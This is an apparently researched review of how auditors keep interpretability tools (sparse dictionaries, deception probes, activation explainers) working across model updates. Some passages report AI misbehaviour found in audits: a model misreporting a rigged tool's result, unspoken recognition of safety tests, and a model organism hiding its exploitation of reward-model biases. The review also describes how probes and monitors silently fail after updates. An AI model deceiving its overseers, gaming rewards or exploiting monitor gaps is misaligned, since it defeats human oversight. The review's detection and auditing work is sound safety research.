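$$\min_T\ \|A_s-A_cT^{\top}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad TT^{\top}=I$$

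The constraint allows rotations and reflections but no stretching, and the solution is called orthogonal Procrustes. To look for a concept, an auditor picks the latents whose labels fit it and writes a vector with 1 for those latents and 0 for the rest. Multiplying this vector by $T$ (after rescaling the rows of $T$) gives a direction in the new model, which the auditor can use for searching or steering.

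To test the translation, Puri and colleagues ranked sentences by how well they matched the translated direction of each of 100 random latents. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is 1 if all the sentences that activate the latent come first. The scores were between 0.36 and 0.49 on models from the GPT-2, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, compared with 0.046 by chance. Using 50,000 sentences instead of 500,000 lowered the score on one Llama layer only from 0.49 to 0.46. Ordinary regression, without the constraint, scored 0.17 on the same layer with the full data.

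Atlas-Alignment did much better on two other tests. Given 20 generated sentences about a concept, it almost always ranked the right unit of a Llama model first, though only among 454 units with reliable descriptions. Steering five layers of that model at once produced about 85% of the possible increase in on-topic text, compared with under 2% for random directions. The method therefore looks good enough for finding places to investigate or for steering towards broad topics, but an average precision below 0.5 is too low for an auditor to trust the translated direction of one latent as a detector.

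### Training a new encoder and decoder for old latents

Ognev and colleagues get a closer fit by building the dictionary for several models from the start. In their method, SharedSAE, the models share a numbered list of 32,768 latents, but each model has its own encoder and decoder. For example, latent 8319 responds to the word "free" in all four models they used, although its direction differs in each.

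For each piece of text, every model's encoder computes a value for each latent. The method scales each model's vector of values to the same length, adds the vectors together, and keeps the 128 latents with the highest totals. Without the scaling, Gemma's much larger activations supplied 93% of the total and largely determined which latents were kept. Each decoder then has to reconstruct its own model's activation from that model's values, and also from each of the other models' values, which encourages each latent to mean the same thing in every model.

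An auditor will usually want to run one model at a time, so in half of the training steps one randomly chosen model alone determines which latents are active. Used this way, the shared dictionary explained 0.803 of the variance on average, compared with 0.831 for separate SAEs. A latent's activity in one model had a median correlation of 0.79 with its activity in another. Pairing the most similar latents from separately trained SAEs gave only 0.45 between models, and 0.77 between two SAEs for the same model.

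A new model can be attached by training only an encoder and decoder for it and freezing everything else. In half of the training steps, the original models' choice of latents serves as the reference, and in the other half the new model chooses alone. The steps in which it chooses alone are essential. Without them, Qwen3.5-2B, whose architecture partly differs from that of the original four, reached a variance explained of only 0.349 when it chose its own latents, compared with 0.779 with those steps included.

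Ognev and colleagues also held out each of the four models in turn and attached it to a dictionary built from the other three. On average, this explained 98% as much variance as the model's own SAE did when that SAE was trained for the same eight passes through the data, and about 95% as much as the fully trained SAE. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a post-trained version of one of the original four models, did as well when attached as with its own SAE, as did Hunyuan-1.8B, whose developer had no model in the original set.

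They also tried two less compute-intensive ways to connect to the same dictionary. One was a linear map into an old model, in the style of Atlas-Alignment. The other trained only a decoder, an approach from Wu and Che (2026), *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*. The table gives variance explained as a share of what the new model's own SAE explains.

| What researchers train | Gemma-3-1B, held out | Qwen3.5-2B |
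|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| Decoder only | 79.5% | 88.1% |
| Linear map to an old model | 69.2% | 67.0% |

Ognev and colleagues built their own versions of both alternatives and tested them on a dictionary designed for their method, so the original designs might do better elsewhere. Still, the decoder-only approach has a drawback for audits that these scores don't measure. In Wu and Che's system, the encoder reads the activations of four reference models, and the new model's activations don't affect which latents become active. An auditor who looks at the active latents therefore sees how the reference models represent the text. The only information about the new model is in its decoder, which shows how strongly each latent relates to that model's activations in general.

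### Connecting to a space that several tools share

An audit team may own tools other than sparse dictionaries. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connect models to a common 3,072-dimensional space, without any sparsity, and then build probes and other tools on it. They call the system a Universal Activation Bus.

Each model has its own pair of linear adapters, one for mapping into the shared space and one for mapping back out. Two small networks, the same for every model, sit between the adapters and the space. Kim and colleagues trained the system on four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. They trained it to recover each model's own activation and the other models' activations, and to place the same text at nearby points whichever model processed it.

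To add a model, they freeze all of this and compute $\mathbf{c}(x)$, the average of the four original models' points for text $x$. The new adapter pair then minimises

$$\|\text{reconstruction error}\|^2+\|\mathbf{z}_{\text{new}}(x)-\mathbf{c}(x)\|^2$$

where $\mathbf{z}_{\text{new}}(x)$ is the new model's point for the same text. No labels are necessary.

The main test was on OLMo-2-7B. For each text, it took one model's point and checked whether the nearest of another model's 3,600 points came from the same text. The nearest point did 88–90% of the time when the adapters were trained on 3,000 matched positions, and 99.6% of the time with 10,000. Using 100,000 brought no real improvement.

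This retrieval test is easier than it sounds, because a point only needs enough information to distinguish one text from the others. With 3,000 positions, mapping activations into the shared space and back gave a variance explained of −0.55, which is worse than always returning the mean. This rose to 0.70 with 10,000 positions and 0.73 with 100,000, though the 3,000-position run also used a smaller batch size. Some loss is likely because OLMo's activations have 4,096 dimensions and the shared space has 3,072.

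The probes transferred well on average. Kim and colleagues trained one probe for each of nine properties on the four original models together and applied each probe to OLMo unchanged. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The average was 0.959 on OLMo and 0.966 on the original models. But the bias probe scored only 0.853 on OLMo, compared with 0.956 to 0.988 on the original models. There is no score for a probe trained directly on OLMo, so the lower score could come from the connection or from how OLMo represents bias.

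Some of the high scores come from easy comparisons. The toxicity probe separates rude online comments from news articles, which differ in much more than toxicity. On OLMo, the four properties whose positive and negative examples came from different datasets all scored at least 0.98. The bias examples come from a single set of questions, only some of which give enough information for an answer. An auditor's question about deception would probably be more like the bias test than the toxicity test.

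An SAE built on the shared space also added 0.398 to OLMo's prediction loss, compared with 0.128 for OLMo's own SAE. Kim and colleagues describe this as retaining 93.8% of the native SAE's usefulness, but that percentage makes the difference look smaller because they measure it against setting the activation to zero, the same unrealistic baseline as in the 2024 Mistral tests.

### What a connection saves

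| Method | Trained for the new model | Kept unchanged | Main saving | Old models needed to read new text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching | Two affine maps, then the whole dictionary | Nothing, after the extra training | Part of the dictionary's training | No |
| Atlas-Alignment | One orthogonal map | Labelled dictionary | Dictionary training and labels | No |
| Decoder-only atlas | Decoder | Encoder, latents and labels | Labels | Yes |
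| SharedSAE | Encoder and decoder | Numbering and labels of latents | Labels | No |
| Activation bus | Two linear maps | Shared space and tools built on it | Training and labels for each tool | No, for tools built on the space |

SharedSAE saves almost no dictionary training. For a model with 2,048-dimensional activations, the new encoder and decoder have about 134 million parameters, as many as a separate SAE of the same size. Attaching each held-out model took 45 to 49 minutes on one GPU. Training the original shared dictionary took longer, probably more than the roughly four hours that Ognev and colleagues report. They also report 62 passes through the data at 11 minutes each, which comes to more than 11 hours. Four hours matches the 22 passes after a restart.

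A bus adapter pair is much smaller, with 12.6 to 25.2 million parameters for the main models. All these methods need paired activations to fit the connector, so a team must keep the old model or its stored activations. An outside auditor may lose access to the old model when the developer withdraws it.

The value of reusing labels depends on how good they are. Ognev and colleagues had a language model label a sample of 100 shared latents and scored each label for clarity on a scale up to 1. Only about 17% of the latents had a shared label that reached 0.9 in at least one model, and those labels averaged 0.85 across all four models. Separate SAEs did no better, with 4–10% of labels reaching 0.9 on their own model, so the weakness comes from automatic labelling rather than from sharing. A team that attaches a new model to such a dictionary still inherits many poor labels.

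There is less evidence on labels for the models attached later, and it comes mainly from six latents chosen because they had clear meanings in the original four models. These latents responded to much the same passages in the new models, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.99. A shared label is also a less reliable guide to a latent's effect on the output, since scores for that effect had an average correlation of only 0.48 across the original models.

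A connector that works well on average can also lose a particular concept. Chen and colleagues moved steering vectors for 20 languages from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. The transferred German vector made the larger model answer in German 83% of the time, almost as often as a vector built for that model (85%). For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. Languages that were common in web text tended to transfer better, which is bad news for auditors interested in rare behaviours. (The native vectors were not always the better ones. For French, the transferred vector succeeded 69% of the time and the native one 9%.)

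Kim and colleagues found a similar gap when they translated OLMo's activations for an activation explainer built for Qwen2.5-7B. A text classifier could identify the topic or behaviour from the explainer's descriptions 85% of the time. It could identify sentiment only 6% of the time, even though the shared-space sentiment probe worked well on OLMo. Anyone who relies on a connected tool for one concept should therefore test the tool on that concept directly on the new model.

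### Models that do not connect

Kim and colleagues chose their models with a compatibility screen, so their results don't apply to new models in general. They fitted a regularised linear map between each candidate and Llama-3.2-3B on 40,000 matched positions. They then tried to match each of 4,096 other positions to its partner in Llama, and kept the models for which more than half of the matches were correct.

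| Model | Correct matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.6% | Kept |
| Falcon3-3B | 99.3% | Kept |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98.9% | Kept |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.6% | Kept |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 4.7% | Rejected |
| Mistral-7B | 2.6% | Rejected |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.7% | Rejected |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0% | Rejected |
| Apertus-8B | 0.1% | Rejected |

No model was close to the 50% threshold, and using Qwen instead of Llama as the reference divided the models the same way. The screen takes little compute and needs no labels, so a team could run it before building a connector.

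A rejection may depend more on the connector than on the model. Ognev and colleagues included Gemma-3-1B, a smaller relative of the rejected Gemma, without trouble, and Wu and Che included a version of Mistral-7B. Puri and colleagues used a Gemma model as their reference model. The choice of layer could partly explain the rejection. Ognev and colleagues read each model at about 85% of its depth, where they found no extremely large activations, while Kim and colleagues read theirs halfway through. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the screen at both depths.

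Passing the screen doesn't guarantee a faithful connection either. Kim and colleagues later attached ten more models from the same families as their original four, with up to 14.8 billion parameters. All ten scored almost perfectly on the retrieval test, but variance explained ranged from 0.98 for Llama-3.2-1B down to 0.59 for Qwen3-14B, the largest. Several of the wider models scored poorly on this measure, which suggests the 3,072-dimensional shared space is too narrow for them.

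Qwen3-14B is also the largest model in any of these experiments, and SharedSAE has only been tried on models of about 1 to 2 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger. The difference in ability may matter as much as the difference in size, since an audit team would be connecting a more capable model to tools built on weaker models.

### Concepts that the old models lack

A frozen dictionary has no latent for a concept that only the new model represents. SharedSAE must represent such a concept with old latents or leave it out, and a rare concept contributes so little to the average error that SharedSAE could easily omit it and still score 98%.

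The activation bus's training objective makes new concepts harder to represent in the shared space. Suppose two texts differ only in a property that the old models do not represent. Their average points $\mathbf{c}(x)$ are then the same, so the second term of the objective pulls the new model's two points together. The reconstruction term pulls them apart, because the new model's activations differ between the two texts. Even if the property survives in the shared space, no existing probe will have been trained to detect it.

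To address this problem, Wu and Che first reconstruct the new model's activations from the latents of their reference models, then train a second SAE on whatever is left over. This remainder should contain anything the old latents can't express. They tested the method on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, each time with a reference set that excluded the model under study. In each model they planted three hidden objectives, one at a time, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. Intervening on the second SAE's latents stopped the behaviour for all three objectives in both models, without affecting controls. In all six runs, with three random seeds for each model, the second SAE's top-ranked latent was the one for the planted objective. On Mistral, neither an ordinary SAE nor a dictionary built to compare two models ranked the planted objective first.

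These objectives were narrow and had distinctive subject matter, so they probably left a clear trace. A model that used familiar concepts for a new purpose might leave very little for the second SAE to find.

The leftover part also contains much more than new concepts. The old latents explained only 41% of the variance in Mistral and 27% in Qwen, compared with 47–69% in the reference models themselves. Most of each new model's activation was left to the second SAE, presumably including many ordinary concepts that the decoder had failed to reconstruct. In Qwen, Wu and Che found a group of latents there for text about emergency powers, media suspensions and putting public order ahead of individual rights. Steering along them changed how the model framed political questions and how often it refused them. This shows that the latents affect Qwen's behaviour, but Wu and Che note that the finding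 is relative to their four reference models. The second SAE's latents also have no labels, so an auditor has to interpret and check each one.

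## Do probes and other tools need the same upkeep as dictionaries?

Probes take much less compute to keep up to date than dictionaries. A team that has saved its labelled texts can fit a probe to a new model in seconds. Tools that describe activations in words can take more compute to train than a dictionary, but with them the team doesn't have to label latents one by one. The team still has to test all these tools on each new model, which is most of the human work.

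### Refitting a probe

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained deception probes for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on sets of only about 200 facts. Each fact appears twice, once after a system prompt telling the model to pretend to be honest and once after one telling it to pretend to be deceptive. The researchers filled in the model's reply with a statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", instead of having it generate one, and recorded the activations. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't simply learn whether the statement was true. The probe is a logistic regression trained to tell from the remaining activations which prompt the model had read.

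Two copies of 200 facts make 400 short texts. If each is 100 tokens long, running them through a model with 9 billion parameters takes $2\times(9\times10^9)\times40{,}000\approx7\times10^{14}$ operations, which one modern GPU can do in a few seconds. Natarajan and colleagues could therefore train 2,000 probes to find out which choices matter.

The 400 texts are not tied to Gemma, so they are the part worth keeping, and the probe itself is disposable.

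The 2,000 probes differed in four ways. The table gives the share of the variation in their scores that each difference explains, along with the results of the same experiment on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used from the reply | 0.6% | 0.3% |

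A team that refits a probe can probably keep its old facts and stay at a similar depth in the model, although the Gemma experiment covered only three layers. The prompts need more care. They matter as much on Llama as on Gemma, but the best prompts may differ between the two, so it would be sensible to save several prompt pairs and compare them on each new model.

### Testing the new probe

That comparison requires examples of the behaviour the team is worried about, which are harder to get. Natarajan and colleagues used ten datasets in which Gemma had lied or answered honestly in more realistic situations. With a standard pair of prompts, the average AUROC was 0.689, where 0.5 is chance. The best single pair raised it to 0.721. Picking the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but the researchers used the test results to choose the pairs, so that figure is an upper bound.

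The standard probe did badly on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to say things they know are false. Its AUROC on one part of the benchmark was 0.374, meaning it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Prompts about lying under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697.

Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest did far better, scoring at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Some of that improvement may come from quirks shared by the lies in one dataset. Still, it suggests that the activations contain a usable signal and that the 200 simple facts are a poor way to find it. A team that needs a reliable probe for one kind of deception should train it on examples of that kind.

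Such examples concern the model's own behavior, so a team has to collect them again for each model. A false statement is a lie only if the model knows it is false, so MASK includes a separate prompt to find out what the model believes. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) asked each of two models 35 questions in a bluffing game and kept those where the model knew the answer and chose to lie. That left 24 questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 11 for Phi-3-mini.

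A probe that works as an alarm also needs a threshold, and the AUROC doesn't help set one. Suppose that scores on harmless conversations follow a bell curve, and a team sets the threshold so that 1% of them trigger the alarm. An update then raises every score, on lies and harmless text alike, by half a standard deviation. The AUROC stays the same, but 3.4% of harmless conversations now trigger the alarm, which means 34,000 false alarms per million instead of 10,000.

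Resetting a probe's threshold is fairly easy, because it takes only ordinary conversations with the new model, nearly all of which will be harmless. Someone should also read the conversations the probe flags, since Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which deception probes often flagged fiction and role-play.

### One probe for several model families

Nyoma tried to avoid refitting altogether with relative representations, which describe an activation by its similarity to the activations of a fixed set of reference texts. If a rotation $Q$ turns an activation $\mathbf{h}$ into $\mathbf{h}Q$ and a reference activation $\mathbf{a}$ into $\mathbf{a}Q$, their dot product does not change:

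$$(\mathbf{h}Q)(\mathbf{a}Q)^{\top}=\mathbf{h}QQ^{\top}\mathbf{a}^{\top}=\mathbf{h}\mathbf{a}^{\top}$$

The rotation that broke the French probe in the earlier example would therefore not affect this kind of probe. The models can also have different widths, since the new description has one number per reference text. Unlike the shared-space probes of Kim and colleagues, this approach needs no trained adapter. A deception probe trained on one model family had an average AUROC of 0.933 on two others. The average fell to 0.821 when Nyoma also changed the method of eliciting the lies.

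The higher figure probably overstates performance. In a related test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, every lie followed the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. Nyoma acknowledges that a probe could do well by recognising the game. Probes trained on lies about geography scored a perfect 1.0 on science and history, and results were close to perfect at every layer, as one would expect from an easy surface difference.

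Nyoma did check whether prompt length explained the results, but for a different signal, called residual rank. This takes the matrix of activations for a passage, with one row per token, and measures how much of it lies outside its eight strongest directions:

$$R = 1-\frac{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_8}{\sum_i\sigma_i}$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ give the strength of each direction, from strongest to weakest. Lies had a higher residual rank than honest answers, but their prompts were also longer. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with repeated "Note:" tokens until the lengths matched. The average residual rank for honest answers rose from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for lies, and all 20 lies still scored higher than the honest answers to the same questions. Length explains about a quarter of the original gap. The padding does not control for the wording of the game, and this test did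 not involve the cross-family probe.

Residual rank needs no training, so it might seem to need no upkeep either. But its typical values differ between models:

| Model | Honest answers | Hallucinations | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.198 | 0.227 | 0.279 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.117 | 0.198 | 0.300 |

A threshold of 0.19 is well above the average score of honest answers on Phi-3-mini but below it on Qwen2.5-7B. Comparing the scores of an honest answer and a lie on the same question avoids this problem, but an auditor who already had such pairs would rarely need the detector.

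### Tools that put activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Researchers insert an activation where a token's embedding would normally go and fine-tune the oracle on questions whose answers they already know. They can get these answers from conversations in which an earlier instruction determines what comes next. For example, if a user has asked for a paradox about quantum mechanics, the right answer to "What will the assistant do?" is that it will present one.

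Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name "activation oracle" in December 2025. They found that oracles answer better after first learning a more general task, such as reproducing the text that led up to an activation. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) describe the training data for a public Gemma 2 9B oracle as smaller than a dictionary's but more carefully selected. The conversations and questions in that data should be reusable on a new model, but the activations have to come from the new model.

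Oracles can guess an answer from the question itself, a weakness that matters for audits. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewording changed the scores by as much as 10%. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle explained the model's answer with an invented story about memorable brand names. The team used a minimal training recipe, so better oracles may do this less.

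A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the kind of explainer that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, works without questions. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser $V$ turns an activation $\mathbf{h}$ into a text $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor $R$ has only the layers up to the one that $\mathbf{h}$ came from, and it has to recover $\mathbf{h}$ from the text alone. Training minimises the average error

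$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h}-R(z)\|^2,\qquad z\sim V(\mathbf{h})$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that let the reconstructor approximate $\mathbf{h}$ more closely.

This objective does not reward readable or true text, and in early experiments some runs began producing gibberish while their scores improved. The researchers therefore first train both parts on pairs of summaries and activations, using Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would need to keep track of in each passage. This warm start brings the variance explained to about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The summaries depend only on the passages, so a team could reuse them for the next model.

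Reinforcement learning takes the most compute. For Gemma 3 27B, it took 576 GPU-hours (1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs) to raise the variance explained at one layer from 0.38 to 0.71. Goodfire's activation run on a trillion-parameter model took fewer GPU-hours.

Using NLAs also takes a lot of compute. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript requires generating about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full.

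These costs make reuse attractive, and there is some reason to think it works. Anthropic usually trains its NLAs on an early post-training version of a Claude model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions and also seem to work on the original pretrained model, but they say they did not study this carefully, and they give no scores.

A team could test it by comparing how much variance the reconstructor explains on the old and new versions, a built-in check that an oracle lacks. But a good score would not show that any particular statement in an explanation is true. On average, deleting a true statement hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual statements.

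### What the explainers found in Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, NLAs helped explain cases where the model replied in the wrong language. In one conversation, the model answered an English prompt in Russian. The NLA explanations referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue, and the model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was changed to "champagne".

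The researchers looked at five such conversations, each with a different language. In all five, the explanations mentioned the language of the coming reply well in advance and rarely mentioned any other, so the researchers suspected that training had taught the model to guess a user's "real" native language. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

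In another test, auditors gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The explanations suggested it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then went back to that answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where it misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. They checked this with attribution graphs, which trace how dictionary latents influence an output, and the graphs also showed the early answer outweighing the tool's.

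The largest study tested whether Opus 4.6 recognises safety tests without saying so. For each transcript, the researchers generated explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's replies and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. To estimate the noise floor, they used 50 coding transcripts from inside Anthropic and flagged two (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

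The 5% threshold is fragile. With 50 tokens per transcript, if just one explanation in a thousand mistakenly referred to a test, about 4.9% of transcripts ($1-0.999^{50}$) would be wrongly flagged. Two out of 50 is also consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 14%.

Better evidence comes from experiments that changed how test-like a situation seemed. The researchers steered the model's activations towards awareness of being tested on six evaluations, and the flagged share rose on all six. It fell when they steered the other way. Rewriting prompts to sound more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations they tried. The measure is therefore useful for comparing two tests of one model. It is less clear whether it can be used to compare an old model with a new one, since the two might need different explainers with different error rates.

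Another experiment gives a reason to train a new explainer for each version. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI investigator audit a model organism based on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model organism's training included documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score a model's replies during training. It then learned to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. With an NLA, the investigator could discover this without seeing any of the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any set-up.

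The NLA's explanations sometimes named the Oxford study, even though its training text did not mention the study. This is probably because the researchers built the NLA from a copy of the altered model, which already contained information about the study. An NLA built before the alteration would have lacked that information.

The choice of layer also affected what an NLA found. One trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model picked up individual biases but not their connection to reward models, while one trained on a layer just before the midpoint found the connection. A thorough audit might therefore need more than one NLA per model, each trained separately.

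### Tools that need little or no training

Balasubramanian and Feizi go further and ask whether training an interpretability tool is necessary at all. Their system, HARP, stores activations in a searchable database, each with the text around it. Given an unfamiliar activation, a language model acting as an agent looks up the most similar ones and reads the surrounding texts to see what they have in common. It averages the activations that share a theme to get a direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1, and removes that direction from the activation $\mathbf{a}$:

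$$\mathbf{a}'=\mathbf{a}-(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{u}$$

Searching again with $\mathbf{a}'$ brings up the next theme. For a song article, the agent might find music first, then artists, then chart positions.

On Gemma 2 9B, the concepts that HARP found covered 1.9 times as much of a passage's content as those from a *Gemma Scope* dictionary, and 1.6 times as much as those from an activation oracle. In detecting a given concept among closely related texts, HARP's AUROC was 0.10 higher than the oracle's. These tests mostly concern what a passage is about, and looking up similar passages reveals that more easily than it reveals something the model has not expressed. The dictionary may also have been at a disadvantage on tasks using the chat model, since it came from the base model.

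The database holds 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, and each combination of model and layer still needs its own. The same texts can be reused, as with probes. Rebuilding the database for a new 9-billion-parameter model takes about $5\times10^{17}$ operations, or less than an hour on one modern GPU, plus the time to index the results.

A database can also have gaps, but they are easier to fill than gaps in a dictionary. HARP at first did poorly on summaries of US bills because its database contained little legal text. Adding a small set of legal documents fixed this, whereas a dictionary would have needed more training.

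The Jacobian lens is another tool that a team can recompute from the model. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how small changes in an activation affect what the model computes later. Averaging Jacobians over many tokens gives one matrix per layer, which turns an activation into a list of tokens that indicate the concepts it represents. The output is in words, so nobody has to label it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar activations, computing a Jacobian for each group and learning which groups to trust. In their tests, the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

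Researchers may even be able to interpret a model's neurons directly. Cammarata's October 2026 Goodfire essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons have understandable functions and that researchers gave up on them too early. In InceptionV1, an older image model, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. With later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that most neurons are now understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters, but calls the general argument a working hypothesis.

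Neurons would have an advantage over dictionaries after an update. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input, so rotating the residual stream does not mix neurons. A neuron also keeps its position when a developer fine-tunes the model. Its role might still change, so someone would have to recheck its label. A newly pretrained model has new neurons with no labels. Using neurons instead would remove the need to train a dictionary but leave much of the labelling.

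### Are dictionaries still worth maintaining?

The table compares the work needed to replace each tool at one layer. The models differ in size, so only large differences in compute are meaningful.

| Tool | Computing for a new model | What carries over | What needs checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Seconds (9 billion parameters) | Texts and prompts | Threshold and performance on the model's own replies |
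| HARP database | Under an hour on one GPU, plus indexing (9 billion) | Texts | Each finding |
| Dictionary | About 12 H100-hours (small model) | Training text | Labels an audit relies on |
| NLA | 576 H100-hours, plus the warm start (27 billion) | Texts and summaries | Each explanation |

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's interpretability teams have both moved away from seeking a complete account of how a model works, the aim that made very large dictionaries seem necessary. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the Google DeepMind team said it would work directly on safety problems and judge its progress by experiments. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring models' activations and investigating the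 causes of bad behaviour. This work is urgent partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

An audit usually starts from a particular question, such as why a model replied in Russian. A probe or an explainer can often address that question without a catalogue of everything the model represents. An auditor with full access to the model and plenty of computing power therefore has less reason than before to carry a whole labelled dictionary from one release to the next.

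Dictionaries still have two uses that the newer tools don't fully cover. They take little enough compute to run on every token, so they could monitor a long training run, which would take far too much compute with NLAs. Probes need even less, but each one can detect only what its designers thought to look for. Dictionaries also provide a separate check on explanations that may be partly invented, as they did for the rigged code tool. For that check, only the labels of the few latents relevant to the explanation need to stay accurate after an update, and a team could recheck those by hand.

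## Which new behaviours can an old tool miss?

An update can give a model behaviours that its tools weren't designed for, and an outdated tool can mislead an auditor about them in four ways. The behaviour may depend on a new feature that the dictionary can't reconstruct, so the feature ends up in the reconstruction error. A new feature may activate an old latent whose label describes something else. A probe's scores may shift so that its threshold misses harmful text or flags harmless text. Finally, a latent may keep an accurate description while its role in the model changes.

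### New features that vanish into the error

Suppose that an update adds a feature that the old dictionary can't reconstruct at all. The feature appears on 1 token in 10,000. On those tokens it carries 10% of a typical activation's variance, all of which goes into the error. Averaged over all tokens, the unexplained share of the variance rises by

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times 0.10 = 0.00001$$

Variance explained therefore falls by about 0.001 percentage points, for example from 80% to 79.999%. Ordinary fine-tuning has a far larger effect. If a dictionary leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, a 2% rise in that share adds 0.4 percentage points, about 400 times the effect of the new feature. A 2% rise is at the low end of what Galichin and colleagues found for chat models.

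Collecting more text barely helps. If the error on single tokens has a standard deviation of 10% of the typical variance, an auditor would have to average over about 400 million tokens before the fall was twice its standard error, even if the update had changed nothing else.

Looking at tokens one by one is no easier. On an affected token, the error rises from 20% to 30%, which is one standard deviation above average. If errors follow a bell curve, about 16% of ordinary tokens have errors at least that large, so nearly 1,600 ordinary tokens would be flagged for every affected one. But an auditor who already had examples of the behaviour could detect the new feature quite easily, because the average error over 200 affected tokens would be 14 standard errors above normal.

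An auditor who has no examples of a new behaviour can look for directions that recur in the old SAE's reconstruction errors. Wu and Che did this by training a second SAE on what the old latents failed to reconstruct. But a recurring direction may not be new. Gupte and colleagues cite earlier work that found structure in reconstruction errors even when the model had not changed.

### New features under old labels

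A new feature usually overlaps a little with some existing latents. Suppose its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that of a latent labelled "fiction", whose encoder and decoder directions are the same. When the new feature has a strength of 5, the encoder computes $0.6\times5=3$ and the "fiction" latent activates. The reconstruction captures $3^2/5^2=36\%$ of the feature's squared length, and the other 64% remains in the reconstruction error. The auditor sees a clearly active latent and may conclude that the model is treating a real situation as a story.

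This is hard to recognise in practice. In one experiment, Chopra found the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations of Gemma 3 1B, then pushed the original model's activations along them. Chopra looked up the existing labels of the latents that switched on or off most often. Some labels fitted the training task, but others concerned unrelated specialised subjects.

Chopra concludes that fine-tuning disrupts unrelated features. But the same labels could also appear if the latents only overlapped with something new or happened to be close to their thresholds. One way to check is to collect the texts that activate a latent most strongly in the new model and relabel it without looking at the old label. If a "fiction" latent now responds mainly to safety tests, the auditor should stop relying on its old name.

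### Probe scores that move past the threshold

A probe can go wrong even when it still ranks harmful text above harmless text. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then applied the same probe and threshold to an updated version of the model, in 18 tests across 16 public updates of models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters.

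The rate of false alarms at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, the update from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Missing harmful prompts is more dangerous than raising false alarms, because nobody complains about missing alarms. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.973 in that case, and it changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 tests.

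The false-alarm rate depends on both the mean and the spread of harmless prompts' scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update widens the spread by 30% without changing the mean, the same threshold lies only $2.33/1.3\approx1.79$ standard deviations above the mean and flags 3.7% of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim examined the base-model tests, across all layers, in which the rate changed substantially. Using the mean and the spread, they could account for the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 86% of cases, compared with 27% using the mean alone.

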